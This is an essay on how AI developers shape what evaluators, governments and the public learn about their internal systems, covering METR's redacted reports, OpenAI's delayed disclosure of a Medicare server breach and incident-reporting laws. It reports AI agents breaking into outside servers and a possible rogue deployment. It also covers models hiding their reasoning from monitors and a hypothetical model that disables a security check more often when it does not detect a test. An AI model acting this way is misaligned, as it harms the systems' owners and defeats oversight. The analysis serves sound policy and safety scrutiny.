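| Contact with staff | Staff who helped METR run the process | A team that OpenAI chose | Anthropic encourages all staff to share information | About 15 interviews on agreed subjects |
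| Who pays | METR's donors; developers give model access and credits | METR takes no payment | METR takes no payment | METR's donors; Anthropic gave free credits |
| What the developer may redact | Any non-public information about itself | Non-public information | Narrow categories | Any non-public information |
| What the public can't see | Supporting details, and how the companies compare | Non-public details of the incident | Customer data, legal advice, model architecture | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

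### A report on four developers at once

The Frontier Risk Report assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that in February and March the agents could plausibly have started a small one, but could not have made it very hard to stop.

METR first wrote a private report for each of the four companies. Each company then chose which of its non-public information METR could use in writing the public report. None of them had a right to approve that report, although METR had to submit some of its earlier evaluations for approval. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits and additions in response.

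However, each company could leave the pilot silently at any time before it approved information for publication. Readers who see the four companies named can't tell whether a fifth took part and withdrew. A company that expected a bad verdict could easily withdraw, and METR knew this while it was working. METR acknowledges that it allowed this partly because it depends on good relations with the companies.

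Those relations also affected what METR wrote. It contested redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that had little to do with its main question. A careful evaluator would often drop such a claim, so the public may have lost little. The missing comparisons are probably a bigger loss, because a legislator would want to know which of the four companies watched its agents least closely. But if METR had compared them, a company that expected to come last would have had good reason to withdraw.

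### Two days at OpenAI that became six

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI finding out what had happened. According to Reuters, they spent six days there over three visits. They had noticed gaps in the data, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit.

If the inquiry had ended on schedule, the researchers would have had to judge the incident from an incomplete record. OpenAI may not have left the gaps deliberately, since logs from so many agents could be hard to assemble. But less skilled evaluators might not have noticed the gaps.

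OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report, which METR published on 26 August. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they acknowledged that their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction were shaped by not wanting to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

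This worry is partly about the public interest, because the public would learn less overall if a blunt report on one accident led developers to keep outsiders away from the next five. But readers can't tell how much the authors softened, and a busy legislator may remember the tone of a report better than its details. Government air-accident investigators can write more freely, because an airline can't refuse to let them in.

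### The negotiations over editorial control

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". But two anonymous sources told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, one person said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

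The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take secrets to rivals. One source said the companies had discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

Both measures would make leaks less likely, but they would make the evaluations worse. An engineer is less likely to criticise her managers in front of a colleague assigned to watch the conversation. A ban on working at two developers would make it hard to find enough evaluators, because few people are qualified. It would also have made the Frontier Risk Report harder to produce, because METR examined four companies in the same month.

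Anthropic replied that Reuters' description did not fit all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval of the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

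Neither reply flatly contradicts the sources. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted to approve some evaluators' reports. OpenAI has less need to approve a full text if it can remove whatever it considers confidential. Reuters saw one contract that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies often put such clauses in supplier contracts, but an evaluator's whole product is information, and nearly everything it learns inside a developer is non-public. The definition of "confidential" may therefore matter more than whether the contract mentions a veto.

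In an open letter in September, evaluators set out their minimum conditions: independent control of their findings, broad access to developers and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. On 14 October METR added more practical proposals. According to CNA's summary, METR says developers should allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and disclose any redactions or limits on access.

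The US government had given evaluators little to bargain with. In late September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement that Trump has called "morally binding". Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but the accord does not specify how evaluations should be done. A developer could apparently keep its promise by choosing a friendly firm, showing it a few documents and approving every sentence of its report.

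Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who now runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that without agreed standards, developers could use access as leverage over what evaluators report. She said evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its new terms on 15 October, the day after METR's proposals. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Those in the top tier, which only METR has reached, have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's. Anthropic can still redact reports from the two upper tiers, but the evaluators can publicly challenge its decisions.

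CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists the subjects Anthropic may redact from METR's reports. They include the customer data, legal material and architecture details that METR is not supposed to see, so the redaction right is probably mainly a precaution in case METR's staff come across some by accident. According to UA.News, METR can describe what kind of material Anthropic removes.

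SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

A company has decent reasons to start a new evaluator on restrictive terms, especially in biology, where a careless sentence could help someone make a weapon. But SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish the review that may decide whether it gets better terms, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism. Anthropic could weaken this incentive by announcing in advance what an evaluator must do to get better terms, and by basing the decision on how well the evaluator protects secrets.

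OpenAI's November agreements restrict contact with employees more, since OpenAI often chooses which ones the assessors may speak to, while Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR. The difference may matter even more now that OpenAI has dismissed the three researchers.

In OpenAI's earlier pilot, which it made public in October, METR and Redwood found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The public therefore has an independent account of the vulnerabilities but only OpenAI's word for the repairs. This drawback has little to do with redaction, and an evaluator with continuing access could check the repairs.

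### Money and job offers

METR uses the free credits it gets from developers for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Its donors could pay for credits if a developer stopped supplying them, but they could not buy access to an unreleased model. Access therefore probably gives developers more influence than money does.

Job offers from developers can also create conflicts of interest for evaluators. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of the team that assessed Anthropic's research speed had discussed a job there, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Evaluators need the same rare skills that developers hire for, so developers will keep making these offers. Some senior bank examiners must wait before joining a bank they have examined, but nobody requires this of AI evaluators who join a developer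 they have assessed.

Anthropic says evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this test fairly well. Faculty, which Anthropic named in September as its first embedded evaluator, is harder to judge because it belongs to the consulting firm Accenture.

In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Accenture has annual revenue of around $70 billion, so it does not depend on Anthropic to survive. But it helps clients adopt Claude, and a damning report from its subsidiary Faculty could hurt those sales. Because of similar conflicts, US law bars accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit.

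Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports, so independence and transparency are critical. When Anthropic announced its partnership with Faculty, the two companies had not settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. If Anthropic treats Faculty as it says it treats other new evaluators, it will be able to approve what Faculty publishes.

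### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In its assessment published on 5 November, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October. It received data on training methods, computing power, headcount and spending on AI agents, among other subjects. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR describing this access as "unprecedented". METR also met frequently with two researchers who it believed knew more than anyone else at Anthropic about measuring the speedup.

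Anthropic still refused a small number of requests because it considered the information too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics. METR did not try the unreleased models itself, though *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR had not asked to.

The work began before Anthropic announced its October terms, and the company kept a much broader redaction right, which let it remove any non-public information. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

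METR could still publish its main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is a 1.9-fold acceleration in the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models. That estimate's confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fit the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, its estimate was 1.4.

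A rate of 1.1 would mean almost nothing had changed, while 2.9 would mean nearly three years of progress in one year. Readers therefore can't confirm METR's "around twice" from the benchmark scores alone. METR also relied on evidence it could not publish, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. It wrote that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR concedes the report does not achieve transparency about the evidence.

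METR's judgement could be wrong, even though it saw far more than anyone else outside the company. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also mentions disagreements within METR's team. Other experts could normally examine the data and argue for a different reading, but the redactions prevent that.

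### Anthropic's defence of the redactions

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety framework, defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. He said METR had complete independence to form its conclusions, many of which matched his own. He accepted that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speedup would have revealed commercially sensitive information and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". In his view, that would have worsened the risks that worried METR.

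The concern about a roadmap is serious. METR believes that most of the speedup comes from AI, and a less careful developer that learned how Anthropic achieved it might do the same. But Anthropic also has the most commercial reason to protect the information that would most help rivals, so outsiders can't tell which motive was behind a particular redaction. Both are reasons to limit what is published, but they don't explain why Congress shouldn't see the full report in confidence. thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

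METR might have been able to publish more under the October terms. Estimates of algorithmic progress don't obviously fall under customer data, legal advice or details of model architecture. But Anthropic said in the same announcement that it can't make all its computing and training information public, and it may interpret those categories broadly. METR's first full assessment under the terms will be better evidence of how they work than the announcement.

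Despite the redactions, METR published several conclusions unfavorable to Anthropic. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public risk report of August put the speedup from AI at less than twofold. The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate of just under twofold. Anthropic thought this was probably too high, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

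In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had written that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company relied on a weak survey of its staff.

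Anthropic's power over what an evaluator examines may matter as much as its power over what the evaluator reports. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped that check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion. Bot Mutiny's summary mentions the change because METR disclosed it, and without that disclosure readers would not have known to ask about it.

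### What readers learn from a redaction statement

METR opens its recent reports by stating whether the developer had the right to redact information and whether the conclusions depend on anything it redacted.

Such a statement solves part of the problem that silence poses in disclosure theory, because an overseer who reads that Anthropic removed important evidence knows that the evidence exists. The November assessment also included a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. A congressional committee could use that table as a list of documents to request.

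Disclosing redactions also subjects the developer to public scrutiny. Several headlines about the November assessment mentioned the missing evidence, and McCandlish had to explain publicly the decision to withhold it. If METR had been unable to mention the redactions, many readers would have accepted the 1.9 figure without question.

But readers still can't tell whether the missing evidence would strengthen or weaken the case for acceleration. thezvi thinks METR is hinting that its full case is stronger than the public one, which is plausible. Evidence of rapid progress could have embarrassed Anthropic, whose chief executive was asking the industry to slow down, but it could also have impressed investors two weeks before the company's shares began trading. An overseer who wants to assume the worst when evidence is withheld would first have to decide which finding would be worse.

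Counting redactions is also a poor way to compare developers. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it, and the company removed nothing. But the review drew only on Anthropic's internal risk report, without the deep access that METR later received. An evaluator who sees raw data will usually face more redactions than one who reads a summary. If people judge developers by how much they redact, a developer can improve its reputation by showing evaluators less.

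The evaluator must also decide which redactions are important enough to mention. For the Frontier Risk Report, the companies removed some details that supported METR's main claims. METR did not consider these details highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so it did not qualify its statement. Another expert might have disagreed, but could not have known that the details had been removed. In November, METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

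Sometimes readers know that a check took place but not how it turned out. In an earlier review of Anthropic's work on sabotage by its models, METR asked the company to confirm several assumptions that the assessment would probably depend on. Anthropic answered, but METR could not publish the answers at the time.

A second opinion on each redaction would help with some of these problems. In an unusual example from Anthropic's August risk report, Claude, the company's own model, reviewed an incident that Anthropic had redacted. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Claude rated the incident important and concluded that the company could publish it in some form. METR can now give similar opinions under the October terms, and it has a much better claim to independence than Claude does.

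METR may not always want to criticise redactions. Bot Mutiny reports METR's warning that its willingness to do so could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator hired by someone other than management would have less reason to fear losing access. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports. The trust had not asked for an audit when The Next Web wrote about the August report.

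## What do governments and the public learn when the company decides what to tell them and when?

An evaluator such as METR can negotiate terms with a developer before starting work. Most governments have no such agreement, and they usually learn about a company's internal systems when the company chooses to contact them. In 2026 OpenAI waited at least 29 days to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had broken into a government website, and no law in force at the time clearly required OpenAI to tell anyone.

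### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026 in Canberra (18 June in California), an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website that publishes figures on Australia's public health insurance system. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency.

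The agent found a way to run instructions on the Medicare server without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or personal information.

Nobody at OpenAI noticed the breach at the time. The company found it after the Hugging Face break-in in July, when it reviewed the records of billions of training and evaluation runs. It then emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public.

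| Date in Australia | What happened | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Agent enters the Medicare portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | Prime minister's office and national cyber officials learn of it | 92 |
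| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 96 |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |

OpenAI had a much better way to reach the government than a public inbox. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met Sam Altman about a week before OpenAI gave formal notice. Altman may not have known about the breach then, but his security team had documented it weeks earlier.

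Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney for the hearing and told the committee that the company's response was "not good enough", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. He said OpenAI had wanted to know more of the facts before contacting anyone. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* also quotes him as saying that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical people to tell.

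OpenAI could have told Services Australia in August that its server had a security flaw. Until the agency fixed the flaw, anyone else who found it could have used it. Waiting for facts makes sense when an early result may be wrong, but the agency did not need to know why the agent had misbehaved in order to fix its server.

Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. This counts in OpenAI's favour, since it could have kept quiet, but the government probably depended on a foreign company to learn about an intrusion into its own website. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar case in Australia, but the committee had no transcripts of its own to check.

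OpenAI says it now notifies people even when it doesn't fully understand what happened. It told the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours, and it has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data.

### The government's own delays

Australian officials were slow too. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice OpenAI's email, and another week passed before the prime minister's office heard about it. Officials spent some of that time confirming that the vulnerability was real. But when warned that a foreign company's AI agent had entered a Medicare server, they should have phoned a senior official before finishing the technical work.

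The government also wanted to control when the public found out. Its internal messages show staff worrying that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. The public can read those messages only because Senator Fatima Payman asked for them. The minister for government services tabled almost 100 pages in parliament on 23 November.

The government has not released the full findings of the "rapid review" it ordered in September. Albanese suggested that national security was the reason, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. A report on weaknesses in government computers could help attackers, but it could also embarrass the agencies that left an email unread. Those agencies helped to write the report, and Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) lists Services Australia among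 the bodies that took part in the review.

On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all. One is that officials should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that this creates no duty and sets no start date. The government says it will introduce legislation in 2027, with a regulator that can penalise companies for failing to report incidents "rapidly". Ministers have not yet said how many days companies will have to report.

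Australian police have not investigated OpenAI, because nobody has formally reported a crime to them.

### Which incidents must a developer report?

In September 2026, OpenAI said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour during training and testing, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. Several governments do require reporting, but most of these requirements apply only to cases of serious harm.

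*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises the Californian and European rules for staff at AI companies. The table adds New York's law and the European Commission's power to demand information.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who receives the report | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, critical incidents | Developer discovers the incident | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services | No, but the state will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027 |
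| SB 53, imminent danger | Developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police | The law does not require it |
| SB 53, internal use | The calendar | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer specifies | California's Office of Emergency Services | No |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developer determines that an incident occurred | 72 hours | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | The office will issue annual reports |
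| EU code of practice | Developer learns that its model was involved in a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office | The code does not require it |
| EU information request | The Commission sends a request | The Commission decides | The Commission | Not normally |

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers deaths or injuries resulting from a loss of control or from unauthorised access to a model's weights, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The only category that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around the company's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during tests designed to provoke it doesn't count.

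California exempts these reports from its public records law, so when its attorney general sued OpenAI in November over what ITPro reports as 80 incidents, the public could not look up how many of them the company had reported to the state. The annual summaries won't show this number either, because they will be anonymous.

The EU's code has shorter deadlines for some harms. Signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Reporting in stages is a good answer to Kwon's explanation for the delay in Australia, because a company can give a warning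 first and add the causes later.

### The Commission's power to ask

An incident report contains what the developer thinks is reportable, but Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission choose what to ask for. The Commission can demand the documentation that a developer must keep about its general-purpose models, and any further information it needs to assess the developer's compliance with the Act. It must state the purpose and legal basis of each request and set a deadline. An independent scientific panel can also ask the Commission to send a request.

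The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. A company that refuses, or that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large developer, that maximum is far higher than California's, which is $1 million per violation.

Meta declined to sign the EU's code. Kodama and Chen quote Commission guidelines which warn that companies that don't sign may face more requests for information, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

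The main weakness of the Commission's power to request information is that it may not know what to ask for. In the case of the 737 MAX, the FAA could not ask about a simulator test it had never heard of. A broad request for every security incident in the past year would partly solve this. But the developer would still decide which events counted as incidents unless the Commission defined the term carefully. The public would learn little directly because the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information.

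### Would any of these laws have helped Australia?

Suppose all of these rules had covered the Medicare breach and that OpenAI discovered it on 12 August. The company would have had until 13 August to meet California's 24-hour deadline, 15 August for New York's, 17 August for the EU's deadline on serious cybersecurity breaches, and 27 August for California's ordinary deadline. Its email arrived on 10 September, two weeks after the last deadline.

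Probably none of them applied. The breach killed and injured nobody, and the damage was far below the $1 billion in SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk. Published accounts describe an agent that attacked an outside server, not one that deceived OpenAI, so it doesn't obviously fit SB 53's remaining category. OpenAI might have mentioned the breach in a quarterly summary of risks from internal use, but only if it thought the incident was relevant to catastrophic risk.

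The RAISE Act was not yet in force, and it resembles SB 53 so closely that it might not have covered the breach anyway.

The EU code comes closest, because an agent that breaks into a government server has caused a cybersecurity breach. It is arguable whether this breach was "serious", since OpenAI says the agent reached no personal data. The AI Act's duties apply to models that companies place on the EU market, and OpenAI had not released this model.

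Australia's existing data-breach law didn't cover the incident either. It requires organisations to report serious breaches of personal information that they hold. OpenAI had entered someone else's server, and it says no personal information was involved. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that companies can currently decide for themselves whether to disclose this kind of incident.

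Even if a reporting law had applied, the Australian government might not have been told. The Californian, New York and EU rules require developers to report to officials in those places, but none requires a developer to notify the organisation its model has attacked. A victim abroad depends on the developer choosing to tell it, or on the officials who receive the report passing it on. Australia's planned law would help Australian victims, but an agent can also attack servers in countries that have no such law.

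These deadlines also start only when the developer discovers or determines something. OpenAI did not notice the Medicare breach for 54 days, nearly two-thirds of the time it took to tell the government, and a faster reporting deadline would not have shortened that period. A developer that rarely checks its agents' behaviour will have little to report and may look safer than one that checks carefully. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors training runs in real time and that an alarm sounds if a model uses the internet in a way it should not. Reporting laws would work better if they required such monitoring.

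Australia seems likely to soften penalties for companies that report promptly, according to HeadTopics. This would reduce companies' temptation to avoid looking for breaches. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome mandatory reporting of breaches by their agents. They may mean it, since a clear rule would save them from inventing their own and would bind their competitors too.

### OpenAI's economic research

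Developers also hold research that governments would like to read but have no legal right to receive. For example, OpenAI's economists are unusually well placed to notice if AI is starting to replace workers, because OpenAI can see how hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT and economists elsewhere have no comparable data.

In December 2025 Wired reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy. Tom Cunningham, an economist on OpenAI's research team, had left in September. Wired reported that he told colleagues in a parting message of a growing tension between rigorous analysis and advocating for the company.

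Kwon, the executive who apologised in Sydney a year later, replied in a memo to staff that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, but that it was more than a research institution. Because it was putting AI into the world, he wrote, people expected it to take responsibility for the results and build solutions. A spokesman told Wired that the economics team did rigorous work to help the public understand AI's effects, including where disruption might arise.

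OpenAI has published uncomfortable findings before. In 2023 its researchers and a colleague at the University of Pennsylvania estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks done by about 80 per cent of US workers. Cunningham co-wrote a large study of how people use ChatGPT, published the month he left. These examples make it hard to believe that the company simply suppresses economic research, but they don't rule out the narrower complaint that it had become more cautious about bad news.

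Kwon's argument is reasonable as a plan for the company but less so as a policy on publication. If OpenAI withholds a finding about job losses until it has a solution to offer, governments will be the last to know, even though they are best equipped to respond. They can extend unemployment insurance or pay for retraining, which OpenAI can't do.

### Meta's research on children in virtual reality

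Two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, had studied how young people used the company's virtual-reality headsets. On 9 September 2025, they told a US Senate subcommittee that Meta's lawyers had screened their work and sometimes blocked research that might have shown harm to children.

Sattizahn described an interview with a family in Germany in which a teenage boy said that adults in virtual reality had sexually propositioned his younger brother, who was under 10. Sattizahn said his manager then ordered him to delete the recording and the notes.

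The Washington Post had reported the allegations a day earlier, based on documents that current and former employees had given to Congress. Some of the documents described advice from Meta's lawyers on sensitive studies, including a suggestion that researchers involve lawyers so that attorney-client privilege would cover their communications. Companies have legitimate reasons to seek legal advice on research with children, but routing a study through lawyers because its results might be damaging makes those results harder for a regulator or court to obtain.

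Meta called the claims "nonsense" and said they rested on selectively leaked documents. It denied having a general ban on research with young people, and said it had approved nearly 180 studies related to its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022, on subjects including youth safety. It also said privacy rules require it to delete information from children under 13 if a parent has not given verifiable consent.

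The privacy explanation may be correct for the German recording, but Meta could still have kept an anonymous note that a family had reported this kind of harm, which was what a child-safety regulator needed.

Meta's figure of 180 studies is harder to interpret. It is evidence against a total ban, but the researchers complained about studies that lawyers changed or stopped, and the figure doesn't show how many of those there were. Outsiders have the same difficulty with OpenAI's economic work. A list of every project the researchers proposed, with the company's reason for each one it dropped, would be much more informative than a count of the ones it approved.

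### Who speaks to legislators?

Legislators usually hear from executives first, which is often sensible because executives can commit the company to changes. In September 2023, US Senate leaders invited Altman, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and other technology leaders to a closed forum on AI. Senators could submit questions only in writing, and several complained about the format.

Private briefings are easier to justify after a security failure, when a company may need to explain how an attack worked. In August 2026 the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to Altman to request a briefing about the Hugging Face break-in, according to MLex's *US Congress calls on OpenAI to explain AI security incident* (2026). But if the company is the only source, the people it briefs may not know which facts are missing.

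Altman declined to appear at the hearing in Sydney. Kwon was senior enough to apologise and announce changes, but Altman had met the deputy prime minister in September and could have answered questions about what he knew then.

Former employees can describe problems that executives have little reason to mention. In September 2024 William Saunders, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that there had been long periods when he or hundreds of other engineers at the company could have bypassed its access controls and stolen its most advanced models. Reuters later reported staff complaints about OpenAI's security, which makes his testimony more credible, although the two accounts may partly come from the same people.

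However, former employees' knowledge goes out of date quickly. Steven Adler told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, until the end of 2024 (transcript on openparliament.ca). Someone in his position can explain how the company made decisions but has no first-hand knowledge of the models it has trained since.

Current employees know the most and have the most to lose. When they disagree with their company, they usually speak anonymously to journalists.

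### What can two dozen anonymous sources establish?

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were warning that some models were too dangerous to release. More than two dozen sources described models that concealed how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. The sources said that in some tests the systems had become difficult or at times impossible to control. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* reported that some insiders wanted new training to stop.

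OpenAI replied that its recently introduced safety rules might delay releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so harmed its own interests. In their replies as IBTimes UK reports them, neither company disputes that models had concealed their reasoning.

A news story with two dozen sources is very unlikely to be invented or to rest on one bitter employee, but the number of sources is much weaker evidence of what most staff believe. Suppose the two companies have 5,000 technical employees between them, and one in 200 thinks the newest models are out of control. A determined reporter could find those 25 people even though the other 4,975 disagree. People who aren't worried also have less reason to call a journalist.

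The sources may not be independent either. If 20 of them heard about the same alarming test at the same meeting, their accounts are little better evidence than one person's. Axios' reporters could ask each source what she had seen herself, but readers don't know how many had first-hand knowledge.

Some of the claims are more believable because other evidence supports them. A 2025 study by Anthropic's own researchers found that models often leave out of their written reasoning something that influenced their answer. It would not be surprising if more capable models did the same. The claim that control was sometimes "impossible" is harder to assess, because it could mean that a model ignored an instruction or that nobody could shut it down. An overseer would need to know which model it was, what the test involved and what happened next.

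Anonymous employees can establish much more when an incident leaves evidence outside the company. Earlier in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Reuters had strong circumstantial evidence that the company knew. It also had accounts from unnamed employees, who said that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet.

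OpenAI confirmed that the attack had happened, but left unresolved whether executives had pressured employees. The company denied that any of its lawyers had done so, but the claim was about executives. The affair also makes OpenAI's delay in the Medicare case look worse. By 7 September the company had publicly said that it needed to be more transparent about misaligned AI, yet it took three more days to email Services Australia about a breach it had documented in August.

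After the Axios report, Representative Greg Casar said the American people deserved to hear directly from the employees. A public hearing would be the hardest way to do that, because witnesses would lose their anonymity. Congressional staff could instead interview them one at a time in private, confirm where they worked, and ask what each had personally seen and which documents would prove it. Staff could then tell whether they had 25 witnesses or one story that many people had repeated. But the employees would have to trust the committee with their names, and federal law gives them little protection if their employer finds out.

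## How could control of the channels be divided?

The employees who took their warnings to Axios gave the public an alarming story without the test results needed to judge it. A better arrangement would get both the warnings and the results to someone who could assess them. Legislators have at least five designs to choose from, ranging from one where the developer's own office controls everything that leaves the company to one where a public authority receives everything and decides what to publish.

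### An invented finding

Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model for in-house coding. The safety team gives the model 1,000 tasks that it could finish faster by switching off a security check. The model switches off the check in 2 per cent of runs where its written reasoning mentions that the task may be a test, and in 12 per cent of runs where it doesn't.

Half the team concludes that the model behaves well mainly when it detects a test, so the company's earlier tests understated the risk. The other half points out that the tasks that look most like tests are also the easiest, so the model has less to gain by cheating on them. The transcripts might settle the argument, but they also reveal a new training method that rivals would like to copy.

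### The same finding under five designs

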